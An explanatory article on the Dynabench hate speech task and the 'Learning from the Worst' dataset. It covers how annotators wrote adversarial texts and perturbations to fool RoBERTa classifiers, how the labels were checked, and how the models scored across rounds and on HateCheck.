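# The Dynabench hate speech task and the "Learning from the Worst" dataset

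## The problem, the platform and the definition of hate

The "Learning from the Worst" dataset contains 41,255 short English texts for training and testing hate speech classifiers, which are programs that label a text as hateful or not. Twenty hired annotators wrote the texts between 21 September 2020 and 14 January 2021, many of them to try to make a working classifier give the wrong label. Bertie Vidgen of the Alan Turing Institute, Zeerak Waseem (now Zeerak Talat) of the University of Sheffield, and Tristan Thrush and Douwe Kiela of Facebook AI Research presented the dataset and the classifiers they had trained on it in *Learning from the Worst*, at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Later papers also call the dataset DynaHate, or Dynabench after the platform the project ran on.

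Hateful texts make up 54% of the collection. The annotators either invented the texts or based them on real posts, which they changed substantially. The project's release notes, *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), offer the full table and a second version without duplicates. The duplicates all come from the first of the four rounds of writing.

### Why earlier classifiers failed

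Hate is rare among ordinary posts, so researchers who label a random sample must read many harmless posts to find a few hateful ones. Many teams therefore searched for posts containing a slur or the name of a group, and labelled only those. This saves labour but biases the sample, because hate that uses none of the keywords never enters the training data. The range of sources is also narrow, with Twitter supplying 27 of 63 abusive language datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski examined in 2020.

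Models could still get high scores on such datasets. On one that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, the best score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 within two years, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a test set drawn from the same search as the training set has the same quirks, so a model that has learned them will do well on both. This is called overfitting, which means that the model relies on patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

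Overfitting to particular words produces false positives, harmless texts that a classifier marks as hateful. The word "gay" occurs far more often in the toxic part of some training sets than in the rest, and models trained on them learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Slurs have a similar effect. People who quote an insult to rebut it (counter-speech) or use a slur that their own group has reclaimed write the words that the classifier has learned to flag, so the errors fall heavily on the people moderation is supposed to protect. Vidgen and colleagues also cite an earlier classifier for prejudice against East Asians, for which 29% of the errors came from similar wording in hateful and harmless texts. Some of those errors involved abuse of a different group.

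False negatives, the opposite error, are hateful texts that the classifier labels as not hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues showed in 2018 that spelling mistakes, digits in place of letters, shifted word boundaries and extra words at the end of a text could make a classifier miss hate. Changing the targeted group sometimes had the same effect, because a model trained on abuse of a few groups may not recognise abuse of another. Models trained on Twitter posts also did worse on posts from Gab, a different social network. Classifiers can also miss hate that uses no abusive words, such as sarcasm or a rhetorical question that insinuates a stereotype, where the reader has to work out what the writer means.

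### Dynabench and its loop

Dynabench is a website for collecting test data against live models. Facebook AI Research opened it to the public on 24 September 2020, three days after the hate speech annotators had started work. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, who designed the platform, justify it in *Dynabench* (2021) by saying that they care much more about a model's worst-case performance, when people are trying to defeat it, than about its average performance on data like its training data.

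The loop starts when a person writes a text that other people would label correctly but that might mislead the model. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives the example of a restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and says it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. The review is positive but uses negative words. The model responds almost at once with a label and a probability, and the writer can see which words most influenced the result. If the model is wrong, the writer can record a guess as to why and then try a variation. Other people later check the label, because a writer can easily appear to beat the model by mislabelling a text or by writing one whose label readers disagree about. Once a round has produced enough texts, the researchers retrain the model on them, and the writers try to mislead the new version.

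Dynabench launched with four tasks. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, it finds the answer to a question in a passage, and in sentiment analysis, it labels texts as positive, negative or neutral. Kiela and colleagues included the fourth task, hate speech detection, because hate speech harms people and classifiers still handled it poorly. Crowdworkers did much of the writing for the other tasks, but the team hired and trained its own analysts for hate speech because it considered online hate too complex for piecework.

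Earlier work had used the same loop. In 2019 Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to "break" a classifier of toxic comments, then retrained it on the examples that fooled it. Their final model was better at classifying offensive text that used figurative language and no swearing. The closer forerunner was Adversarial NLI, a dataset for natural language inference that Nie and colleagues, including Kiela, collected over three rounds. Writers received a passage and a target label, and had to produce a sentence that fit the label but fooled the model. Models that scored above 90% on the standard datasets for the task could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds. Vidgen and colleagues' addition for hate speech was to combine this loop with perturbations, which are minimally edited copies of a text that carry the opposite label.

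Kiela and colleagues concede several objections to the method. People who write to fool a model do not write like people who post online, and training only on such material can make a model worse on ordinary text. Bartolo and colleagues found this loss in question answering, although mixing adversarial and ordinary data avoided it. The texts may also be tailored to the weaknesses of one model, a concern that applies to the hate speech task because every target model had the same architecture, that of the language model RoBERTa. Adversarial examples can cost more too, with each one in Adversarial NLI costing about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for examples in two conventional datasets. The data can still be useful, but success on adversarial texts is weak evidence of performance on an ordinary feed.

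After a year, Facebook AI (2021) let outside researchers set up their own tasks. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dynatask* that the platform had 24 tasks and about 559,000 examples, and that hate speech had grown into several projects, including one on hate expressed with emoji. Facebook then gave up the platform. The old code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, directs visitors to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its hardware benchmarks. MLCommons later placed Dynabench in a working group on data-centric machine learning, together with DataPerf, which evaluates dataset quality. On MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page, the group promises to support existing tasks and three new ones a year. The page does not mention the hate speech task, so it is unclear whether that task still accepts entries.

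### How to read the scores

Four measures recur in the literature on this dataset. Suppose annotators enter 100 texts, of which 40 are hateful and 60 are not. The classifier flags 50 as hateful and is right about 30 of them.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful: 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags: 30 of 40, or 0.75. Low precision means many false positives, and low recall many false negatives. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

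F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Here it comes to 0.67 for the hateful class. The same calculation for the other class starts from the 50 texts that the classifier passed, 40 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.80, recall is 40 of 60, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.73. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.70 in this case. Some papers multiply it by 100.

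A classifier that labelled every text as not hateful shows the advantage of macro F1 over accuracy. It would label 60 of the 100 texts correctly, for an accuracy of 60%, but its F1 on the hateful class would be zero and its macro F1 only 0.375.

The model error rate is the share of the annotators' entries that the target model, the classifier they are trying to fool, gets wrong. In the example, the model misses 10 hateful texts and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, so the rate is 30%. A lower rate is better, but it also depends on the annotators. If they become more skilful between rounds, the rate may not fall even if the model has improved. Dynabench uses a stricter version, which divides the number of errors confirmed by other people by the total number of examples. Kiela and colleagues report a rate of 43.9% on that measure for the hate speech task, the highest of the four tasks, but they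 warn against comparing tasks because the interfaces and models differed.

### What counts as hate

Every measure above assumes that the labels are correct, which depends on how hate is defined. Vidgen and colleagues took their definition from a 2012 paper by Warner and Hirschberg, which describes hate as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics". The paper's examples of such characteristics are religion, sexual orientation, gender and ethnic origin. Under this definition, telling a stranger that they are a complete joke whom nobody respects is abusive but not hateful. Swearing at a broken cup and ranting against capitalism are not hateful either. Many older datasets used different definitions. The pooled training data for the first target model mixed hate with general toxicity, so some of that model's mistakes may reflect a different definition rather than a failure to interpret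 the text.

Annotators also gave hateful texts one of five types:

| Type | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | Explicit attacks on a group, or insults to it | 9,907 |
| Animosity | Implicit or subtle abuse of a group | 3,439 |
| Dehumanization | Treating people as less than human, often by likening them to insects, germs or rats | 906 |
| Threatening language | Intending, supporting or encouraging harm to a group or its members | 606 |
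| Support for hateful entities | Glorifying or justifying hateful acts, events, organisations, tropes or individuals | 207 |
| No type recorded | All hateful texts from round 1 | 7,197 |

Annotators recorded neither type nor target in the first round (R1), which supplied almost a third of the hateful texts (last row), although the paper's abstract describes fine-grained labels for each hateful entry. Any study of types or targets is therefore limited to the 15,065 hateful entries from the later rounds. Of those, 66% are derogation and little more than 1% are support for hateful entities. Since a tenth of each round went into its test set, only about 20 texts of the rarest type are likely to be available for testing, too few for a reliable score. In any case, the target models predict only the two main labels.

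The annotators worked from a list of 29 target identities but could go beyond it. The list covers disability, gender, immigration status, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, national origin and class, and includes five combinations such as Muslim women and Black men. One text can attack several groups. The most frequent targets are Black people (2,278 entries) and women (2,192), followed by Jewish people (1,293) and Muslims (1,144). The rest of the top ten are trans people (972), gay people (875), immigrants (823), disabled people (575), refugees (533) and Arabs (410). The release notes also have codes for elderly people and Russians, who are not on the list, but no code for Hindus, who are. Two further codes, for Nazis and Hitler, mark whom a text supports rather than whom it attacks.

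The definition of hate excluded abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals. Replacing "women" with "men" in an abusive sentence about women therefore changes its correct label from hateful to not hateful. A classifier learns to label abuse of the excluded groups not hateful to the extent that its training data contain examples of it. A classifier trained on few such examples might still flag an insult to men because the wording resembles insults to women. The number of examples is hard to establish because the release doesn't record targets for texts labelled not hateful.

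Vidgen and colleagues briefly justify the boundary by saying that hate can target any "vulnerable, marginalized or discriminated-against group". The argument behind this is that abuse of a group that already faces discrimination adds to an existing harm and can help drive its members out of public discussion, while an insult to a dominant group rarely does either. A rule that protected all groups equally would classify angry complaints by minorities about the majority as hate. A team of 20 annotators also had reason to focus on the groups it expected to suffer most of the harm.

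Warner and Hirschberg's wording, though, contains no such restriction. Being white is an ethnic characteristic and being male is a gendered one, so excluding these groups is a decision added to the definition. Which groups are dominant also varies from place to place, and a short text seldom reveals where its author or readers live. Users can find the resulting labels plainly wrong. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, a user of a different hate speech collection asked why "white people are trash" had the same label as a compliment to a Kenyan girl. One of that collection's creators replied that the user should think more carefully about how hateful the examples were.

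The effect of the exclusion depends on what the classifier is for. In a study of how much abuse reaches marginalised groups, it keeps irrelevant texts out of the count. On a platform whose rules protect every race, sex and orientation, it produces false negatives. The dataset's own test sets cannot reveal these errors because those answers count as correct there. Such a platform would need additional training data and a separate test.

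## How the texts were written, paired and checked

To train the first model that annotators would try to fool, Vidgen and colleagues pooled 11 public English datasets of hate and toxicity and removed the usernames. This pool, called R0, contains 468,928 entries, of which 22% are labelled hateful or toxic. The model trained on it, M1, was the target for the first round. M1 is the base version of RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters, plus a final layer that chooses between the two labels. The later target models differ mainly in their training data.

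Four rounds of writing followed:

| Round | What the annotators did | Target model | Entries | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Invented texts freely | M1 | 11,157 | 65% |
| R2 | Wrote texts of assigned difficult types, then edited them | M2 | 9,996 | 50% |
| R3 | Adapted real hateful posts, then edited the results | M3 | 9,950 | 50% |
| R4 | Did the same, with one target group per annotator | M4 | 10,152 | 50% |

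From R2 on, half of each round consists of perturbations, each paired with an original that has the opposite label, so the hateful share settles at 50%.

### From free invention to real posts

In R1 the annotators had no advice on how to beat M1 and could learn where it was weak only from its live answers. M1 failed on many kinds of text that earlier research had already found difficult, so for R2 the team used that research to draw up a list of 22 pivots, 10 hateful and 12 not. Annotators received a few pivots each but could also use others or none.

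One hateful pivot is abuse in positive words, such as a sentence about how much the writer loves it when a certain group leaves the office. The word "love" often leads classifiers to label a text as harmless. Another pivot is the rhetorical question. A third puts spaces between the letters of a slur or a group's name. People can still read the word easily, but the spaces break it into pieces that the model may not recognise.

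By contrast, the harmless pivots, such as counter-speech, use words that classifiers associate with hate. Some use a word that can name a group but here means something else, as in a complaint that "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood". Other harmless pivots include swearing without a target and abuse of individuals, animals, objects and institutions.

The pivots produced variety, but some annotators wrote unrealistic texts to fit them. Others used templates, entering the same sentence many times and changing only the group. In discussions they said that they wanted to cover every group, and that a sentence that had fooled the model once would probably fool it again. But a classifier can easily learn a repeated sentence pattern, and learning it does little to help the classifier detect other hate. The team banned templates and dropped the aim of covering all groups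 equally.

For R3 the annotators searched the internet for real hateful posts to use as inspiration, and had to make at least one substantial change before entering a text. R4 kept this procedure but gave each annotator one group to concentrate on, such as Muslims or women. Concentrating on one group gave them time to learn how people in particular forums talk about it, including the neutral discussions that a classifier might confuse with abuse.

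### Retraining between rounds

After each round the team put 80% of the new texts into a training set, 10% into a development set for choosing settings and 10% into a test set. The new training texts were few compared with R0 (about 9,000 from R1, against almost half a million in R0), so the team upsampled them, adding several copies of each to give them more weight. They tried upsampling factors from 1 to 100, and up to 200 for the last model, and kept the one that scored best on the newest development set.

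- M2 was the result of training on R0 plus 5 copies of the R1 training texts.
- M3 added 100 copies of the R2 training texts to M2's data.
- M4 added a single copy of the R3 training texts to M3's data.

The factors make the mixtures very different. A hundred copies of about 8,000 R2 texts come to some 800,000 entries, more than the whole of R0, while the R3 texts make up less than 1% of M4's training data. M3 and M4 were therefore trained on almost the same material, so comparing them is a weak test of how useful the R3 texts are. Although the factors ranged widely, scores typically varied by not much more than 5% during the search.

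### How a pair works

The dataset has about 15,000 perturbations. Annotators followed four rules when writing them: the new text had to be realistic, it had to clearly fit its new label, the edits had to vary in type and in the groups they concerned, and each change had to be as small as the other rules allowed.

An annotator could make the hateful claim that Muslims are a threat to the UK non-hateful by negating it ("Muslims are not a threat to the UK") or by changing the sentiment so that the sentence welcomes Muslims. Quoting the claim and calling it bigoted also reverses the label, because the writer now opposes it. The annotator could also change the target and call the local council the threat, since criticism of an institution is not hate under the project's definition.

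Suppose a classifier has learned to treat the word "Muslims" as a sign of hate and ignores everything else. It must give the original and the negated sentence the same label, because both contain the word, so it will always get one of them wrong, whatever weight it gives the word. To get both right, it has to use what differs between them, here the word "not". Training on a large and varied collection of such pairs should therefore make it rely less on the identity term and more on the claim about the group.

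Some edits are large. In an earlier version of their paper, Vidgen and colleagues report that turning an R2 original into its perturbation took 29 single-character changes on average, while the originals averaged 73 characters. An annotator who rewrites that much may introduce new patterns along with the intended difference. In 18 pairs, the edit does not reverse the label. Users can find and remove these pairs because each row of the released table gives the identifier of its partner, according to the release notes by Vidgen and colleagues.

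Gardner, Basmova and colleagues introduced contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) and built them for ten existing datasets. They were concerned that datasets have systematic gaps. In one natural language inference dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur where one sentence follows from the other. A model can overfit by relying on such words, and an ordinary test set hides this because it has the same gap. A small edit that keeps the word but changes the correct answer exposes the overfitting.

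Gardner and colleagues advised against showing writers a model's answers, because the edits would then drift towards that model's quirks. Vidgen and colleagues followed this advice by having annotators write the perturbations offline. In each later round, half the texts were originals written to find the current model's mistakes, and half were perturbations written to mark the boundary between hate and harmless text, whether or not the model got it wrong. Vidgen and colleagues used the perturbations for both training and testing, whereas Gardner and colleagues intended contrast sets for testing and kept them out of training, because a model might learn shortcuts from the edits too.

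A later experiment on this dataset gives some support to that worry. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) compared two classifiers built on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, one trained only on originals and the other on an even mixture of originals and perturbations. Training on the mixture cut the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags, from 0.24 to 0.08 on HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 simple test cases that each probe a known weakness. On real tweets containing identity terms, it raised the rate from 0.36 to 0.43. The classifier trained on the mixture was still better overall on the tweets, because it missed 24% of the hateful ones instead of 44%.

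Sen and colleagues explain the contrast by the kinds of edit. About 55% of the edits change emotional words, which helps with plain test sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". But when an edit replaces the target, for example changing "black people" to "the local council", only the identity term separates hate from harmless text, so the pair teaches the classifier to use that term. Classifiers trained only on edits to identity terms had especially high false positive rates, and mixing in other edits lowered them. Pairs therefore stop a model from relying on identity terms when the edit changes negation, sentiment or quotation and leaves the term in place, but not when it changes the target.

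### Checking the labels

In R1, one other annotator checked each text, and the team discarded 385 texts as entirely wrong. From R2 on, three to five annotators checked each original that the target model had misclassified, and one annotator checked each perturbation. They could accept a text, mark its label as incorrect, or flag it because it was unrealistic or had the wrong type or target. An expert reviewed originals that at least two annotators had marked as incorrect or flagged, and perturbations that their one annotator had marked or flagged. Originals that the model had classified correctly did not go through this check, so their labels depend on the writer alone.

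According to the earlier version of the paper, an expert reviewed 410 originals from R3, reversed the label of 163, corrected the type or target of 130 and left 117 unchanged. The first judges had accepted about 85% of that round's perturbations.

Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement on the originals with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

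alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With flags counted as rejections, alpha was 0.815 in R2, 0.55 in R3 and 0.52 in R4. Disagreement therefore rose from less than a fifth of the level expected by chance to almost half of it.

Changes in the texts explain much of this fall in agreement. R3 originals averaged 205 characters, almost three times as many as those in R2. Animosity, the label for implicit or subtle abuse, rose from 15% of hateful entries in R2 to 24% in R3 and 29% in R4. Readers of such texts have to infer what an unknown writer meant without seeing the surrounding conversation, so even careful readers can disagree. Some of the disagreement was about realism, type or target, not whether the text was hateful. But alpha still falls when flags are not counted as rejections,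 from 0.926 in R2 to 0.73 in R3, so people also disagreed more about the main label.

These figures cover only texts that had fooled a model, which are likely to be harder than the rest. Agreement in other hate speech datasets has been as low as 0.19. Still, the final label for subtle hate is often an expert's choice between defensible readings. A classifier marked wrong on such a text may have given the same answer as one of the trained annotators, and a perfect score on these rounds would partly reflect agreement with the experts.

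### The annotators and their habits

Ten of the 20 annotators worked for 12 weeks, and the other ten joined for the last four. They earned £16 an hour, about 50% more than the local living wage. Each had a half-day of training, a test assignment and at least one individual session. The team met daily. Two experts in online hate supervised the work, answered questions by message and updated the guidelines after each round.

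Of the annotators, 65% were under 30 and 70% had a master's degree or doctorate. Women made up 65% of the group and British citizens 60%. Some 70% identified as white, 20% as Middle Eastern and 10% as belonging to two or more ethnic groups. More than half had been targets of online abuse. Black people are the most frequent target in the dataset, but no annotator identified solely as Black, so people without direct experience of anti-Black hate wrote and judged much of it.

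Twenty writers produced the 41,255 texts, about 2,000 each, which is enough for a model to learn individual habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) measured this effect on three datasets by testing models only on writers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split. The new writers' questions might have been harder, so the researchers also took the most productive writers one at a time and moved some of their questions into the training set. Accuracy on each writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that unfamiliar style was the problem. The effect was marginal on a dataset with about 400,000 examples and 380 writers.

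Vidgen and colleagues found the same weakness in R2. Their model did well when the same people had written the training and test texts, but substantially worse when the team held out some annotators. They therefore arranged the test sets so that about half the entries come from annotators who wrote nothing in the training and development sets. This makes the scores a better measure of how a model handles new writers, but on the other half a model can still benefit from having trained on texts by the same people. The held-out annotators also had the same training and guidelines as everyone else, so their entries are an easier test than texts by strangers would be. The released table includes an anonymous code for each writer, which allows stricter splits.

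### Helping annotators who run out of ideas

Each writer can think of only so many ways to fool a model, and paying them to invent more is slow. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider looked for ways to help writers in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024). They built GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 texts, on Dynabench over four rounds. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round. The target model was a German language model with about 335 million parameters.

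The annotators began by writing freely, as in R1. In the next round the team machine-translated the English texts from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset and kept those that the model got wrong. Annotators checked that each translation still made sense in German and were free to write new texts inspired by them. The third source was a million newspaper sentences, of which the model flagged 8,056. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so almost all of these were likely to be false positives, and annotators confirmed the labels of 3,227. In the last round the annotators made contrast pairs from earlier texts that the model had misclassified or was unsure about.

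Freely written texts fooled the model only 41% of the time, whereas nearly all the translated and newspaper texts had fooled it before an annotator saw them. Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on GAHD's test set and the German version of HateCheck. To compare the strategies fairly, the researchers also added 800 texts from each to the original training data. The original data alone gave an accuracy of 76.8% on HateCheck.

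| Source of added texts | Size of round | Hateful | Change in HateCheck accuracy with 800 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 2,175 | 46% | +2.8 points |
| Translated texts | 4,134 | 74% | +1.2 points |
| Newspaper sentences | 3,227 | 1.5% | −2.1 points |
| Contrast pairs | 1,460 | 39% | +1.3 points |
| Mixture of all four | – | – | +9.8 points |

The mixture gained far more than any single strategy and came close to the 12.2 points that the researchers gained from all 7,701 training texts. The balance of labels may be part of the reason. The newspaper sentences, almost all harmless, made the model better at accepting neutral statements about groups but worse at recognising threats, while the mostly hateful translations had the opposite effects. But the free writing was 46% hateful and still added less than 3 points, so balance cannot be the whole explanation, and variety seems to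 have helped too.

Agreement in GAHD was also high, with a Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, of 0.83 for free writing and 0.89 for contrast pairs. The instruction to avoid borderline cases helps explain this. After the first round, the team also asked annotators to hint at the writer's attitude whenever a text quoted hate. These rules make labels more consistent but exclude some of the ambiguity that lowered agreement in R3 and R4.

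In their report for the Swiss communications office, *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection*, Schneider and Goldzycher (2024) conclude that each handwritten text helps more, but that checking ready-made candidates is faster and can make up for this by producing more examples. The report includes an earlier analysis in which the contrast pairs had almost no effect on GAHD's test set, although the later paper found a clear gain from every round. Neither analysis found an improvement on the older datasets of German social media posts and newspaper comments, where scores fell slightly once the translated texts were added. Schneider and Goldzycher point out that those older test sets contain the sampling biases that adversarial data is meant to correct, and that neither kind of dataset matches the texts a classifier would receive in use.

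## What each round did for the classifiers

### How often annotators fooled the models

The target models became harder to fool as the project went on. Vidgen and colleagues report that M1 misclassified 54.7% of the entries in R1. The rate fell to 34.3% for M2 in R2 and 27.8% for M3 in R3, then stayed level at 27.7% for M4 in R4.

Their text and their table disagree about which label caused more trouble. According to the text, M1 failed on 64.6% of the hateful entries in R1 and 49.2% of the harmless ones. The table has these figures the other way round, and it must be right, because R1 has 3,960 harmless and 7,197 hateful entries:

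(64.6% × 3,960 + 49.2% × 7,197) / 11,157 = 54.7%

Swapping the two percentages would give a total of 59.1%, which does not match the published figure. M1 therefore flagged almost two-thirds of the harmless texts as hateful and missed about half of the hateful ones.

Of the types of hate, the models missed threats least often (18.2%) and support for hateful entities most often (55.4%), probably because threats usually contain a violent verb, while praise for a hateful person or event may contain no hostile words. The 55.4% figure is based on only 207 entries, so it could easily be several points off.

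In the earlier version of their paper, Vidgen and colleagues also broke down M2's errors by pivot:

| What the annotator tried in R2 | Correct label | M2's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long text | Hateful | 75% |
| Positive words | Hateful | 58% |
| Rare words | Hateful | 36% |
| Misspelling with swapped characters | Hateful | 20% |
| Nothing in particular | Hateful | 66% |
| Counter-speech by someone outside the group | Not hateful | 70% |
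| Neutral or positive talk about a group | Not hateful | 68% |
| Swearing | Not hateful | 55% |
| Nothing in particular | Not hateful | 5% |

Harmless texts fooled M2 only if they used words often associated with hate. Hateful texts fooled it two-thirds of the time even when the annotator used no particular trick. Misspelling, the best-known way to evade a filter, was the least effective.

The fall in the error rate between R1 and R2 exaggerates the effect of retraining. The published rates are consistent only if calculated over all 41,255 entries, so from R2 on they include the perturbations, which annotators did not write to fool a model. The earlier version gives higher rates for the originals alone, 55.7% for M2 and 35.8% for M3. It also gives 72.1% for M1, but R1 had no perturbations, so the difference from M1's published rate must have another cause.

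Kiela and colleagues give the stricter rate for the whole task as 43.9%, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures because pooling the four published rates gives 36.6%. They provide no breakdown by round that would explain the gap.

Both versions of the paper show a clear decline in how often annotators fooled the model, but the annotators' work also changed between rounds. By R3 they had weeks of practice, so Vidgen and colleagues argue that the decline understates the model's improvement. However, the annotators also had to stay close to real posts, which may have left them fewer ways to fool the model.

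### Scores on the same texts

Testing every model on the same texts removes this problem. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five training runs, on each round's development set and on the R4 test set. The last row shows a model that Vidgen and colleagues trained only on the R2 texts.

| Model | R1 dev. | R2 dev. | R3 dev. | R4 dev. | R4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 41.40 | 61.06 | 58.18 | 55.46 | 60.91 |
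| M2 | 95.38 | 68.86 | 66.46 | 63.17 | 60.87 |
| M3 | 94.55 | 85.04 | 76.77 | 74.40 | 74.83 |
| M4 | 94.92 | 85.32 | 77.52 | 76.42 | 75.97 |
| R2 texts only | 81.28 | 84.36 | 75.80 | 74.29 | 74.88 |

M1 scores higher on every later round than on R1, although its training data included none of those rounds. Annotators wrote the R1 texts to fool M1 and the original texts in later rounds to fool its successors, so even an unchanged model would have made fewer errors after R1. But the models did improve, since M4 scores 15 points higher than M1 on the R4 test set.

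Almost all of that improvement came between M2 and M3. Training on the R1 texts raised the score on R1 from 41 to 95, but M2 is no better than M1 on the R4 test set and worse on the R3 test set. On the development sets for both rounds, however, M2 is about 8 points ahead, so it is unclear whether training on R1's freely invented texts helped the model on later rounds.

The perturbations may explain part of this conflict. A model that gives both members of a pair the same answer gets the perturbation right whenever it gets the original wrong. In the earlier version, a model trained only on R0 scored 40 on the R2 originals and 77 on their perturbations, while M2 scored 48 and 73. The R0 model also beat M2 by 8 points on that version's R3 test set, which contained only perturbations. A model can therefore do well on perturbations because it fails on originals, and the ranking of two weak models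 depends on how many of each the test set contains. M3 scored above 90 on both the originals and the perturbations in R2, which it could not have done by giving both members of each pair the same answer.

R2 mattered most for training. A model trained on only about 8,000 R2 texts matched M3 on the R4 test set (74.88 against 74.83), although M3 had also trained on almost half a million older texts and all of R1. The extra data did help M3 on the R1 test set, where it leads by 13 points.

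The reason the R2 texts were so useful is harder to identify, because R2 introduced pivots and perturbations together and its annotators were more experienced than in R1. The later comparison by Sen and colleagues varied the share of perturbations but not the use of pivots. Separating the two effects would require training one model on texts written with pivots but no perturbations, and another on pairs of original and perturbed texts written without pivots.

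The last two rounds added little as training data. M4 gained about one point over M3 on the R4 test set, which is unsurprising because they trained on almost the same data. But a model trained only on R4 texts scored 72.5 on the R4 development set, slightly below the model trained only on R2. Adding the R4 texts to all the earlier data left the score at about 76. R3 and R4 are more useful as tests, since none of the models scores close to perfect on them.

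### HateCheck

All these test texts came from the same project as the training data, so Vidgen and colleagues also ran their models on HateCheck. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built this test suite from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. It has 18 groups of hateful cases and 11 groups of harmless ones that resemble them. For example, the harmless "I love immigrants" differs by one word from a hateful case. Other harmless cases quote hate to condemn it, or abuse something that is not a protected group ("I really can't stand cauliflower").

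Most cases come from templates that name one of seven groups, so users can compare how well a classifier protects each group. Five annotators judged every case, and Röttger and colleagues dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label, so the labels are much clearer than those of R3 and R4.

M1 classified 60% of the cases correctly and M4 95%, though Kiela and colleagues give 94% for the final model. Since 69% of the cases are hateful, a program that flagged everything would have beaten M1. A model can also score well overall while wrongly flagging many of the harmless cases, because they are the minority. M2 classified only 67% of them correctly. Even if all of M4's errors were on harmless cases, it would still have classified more than 80% of them correctly.

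Röttger and colleagues had already tested Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, in December 2020. They counted a text as hateful if Perspective scored it above 50% for attacks on identity. Perspective classified 77% of all cases correctly, including 90% of the hateful ones but only 48% of the harmless ones. It correctly labelled as harmless just 4% of the sentences that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 16% of those that quote hate to condemn it. By contrast, a second commercial service, SiftNinja, labelled most texts harmless and caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

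M4 beat Perspective by 18 points on HateCheck, but the comparison favours M4. HateCheck has sets of cases for several of the R2 pivots, such as counter-speech and letters with spaces between them. Vidgen and Waseem worked on both projects, and both teams chose their difficult cases partly from earlier studies of classifiers' errors. M3 and M4 had therefore been trained on the kinds of cases that HateCheck tests. All seven target groups in HateCheck are also among the ten most frequent targets in the dataset, so it doesn't measure how M4 handles hate against groups that the annotators seldom wrote about.

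HateCheck is also easy by design. Its cases average 48 characters, against 205 for the R3 originals, and M4's macro F1 on R4 is still only 76. Röttger and colleagues stress that their suite has "negative predictive power", meaning that a failure proves a classifier has a weakness, but a pass shows only that it lacks that particular one. M4's HateCheck score is good evidence that the later rounds corrected M1's tendency to judge texts by a few words, at least in short and plain sentences, but it is little evidence of how M4 handles long or ambiguous posts.

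### The missing comparison

None of these results shows that the model in the loop was necessary. Vidgen and colleagues did not collect the dataset needed to test that, which would have been the same size and written by similar annotators with the same training and guidelines, but without a model to fool. If a classifier trained on such a dataset had done as well as M3, M3's performance would be attributable to skilled writers, pivots and perturbations.

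Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran this comparison for a different task. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups, which all wrote questions about the same short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote with no model. All three received the same base pay, but the first two also earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong. The researchers then built training sets with equal numbers of questions per passage, so the sets differed only in how the questions were written.

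Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa answered 21.9% of the questions in one such test exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But across 12 datasets from other sources, most of them not adversarial, BERT did significantly better on 9 after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. On a set of biomedical questions, the scores were 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training.

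One reason may be that the bonus narrowed what people wrote. When workers noticed that BERT was good at questions about people and dates, they asked fewer of them and more that required arithmetic. Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of questions from the adversarial groups usually made better training data than only the questions that had fooled the model. This supports Vidgen and colleagues' decision to keep the texts that their models classified correctly.

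In question answering, the harm was smaller when the researchers added the new questions to existing training data. M2, M3 and M4 are closer to that case because they were also trained on R0. The harm may therefore be weaker here, especially as annotators wrote the perturbations offline.

More rounds might also change the result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 rounds of data for natural language inference. One group of crowdworkers wrote examples without a model, one against a fixed model and one against a model that was retrained after every round. The classifiers were tested on about 1,000 sentences that researchers had written without a model. After four rounds, the group without a model had produced the best training data. After 20, the classifier trained on the retrained-model group's data made 26% fewer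 errors than the one trained on data written without a model.

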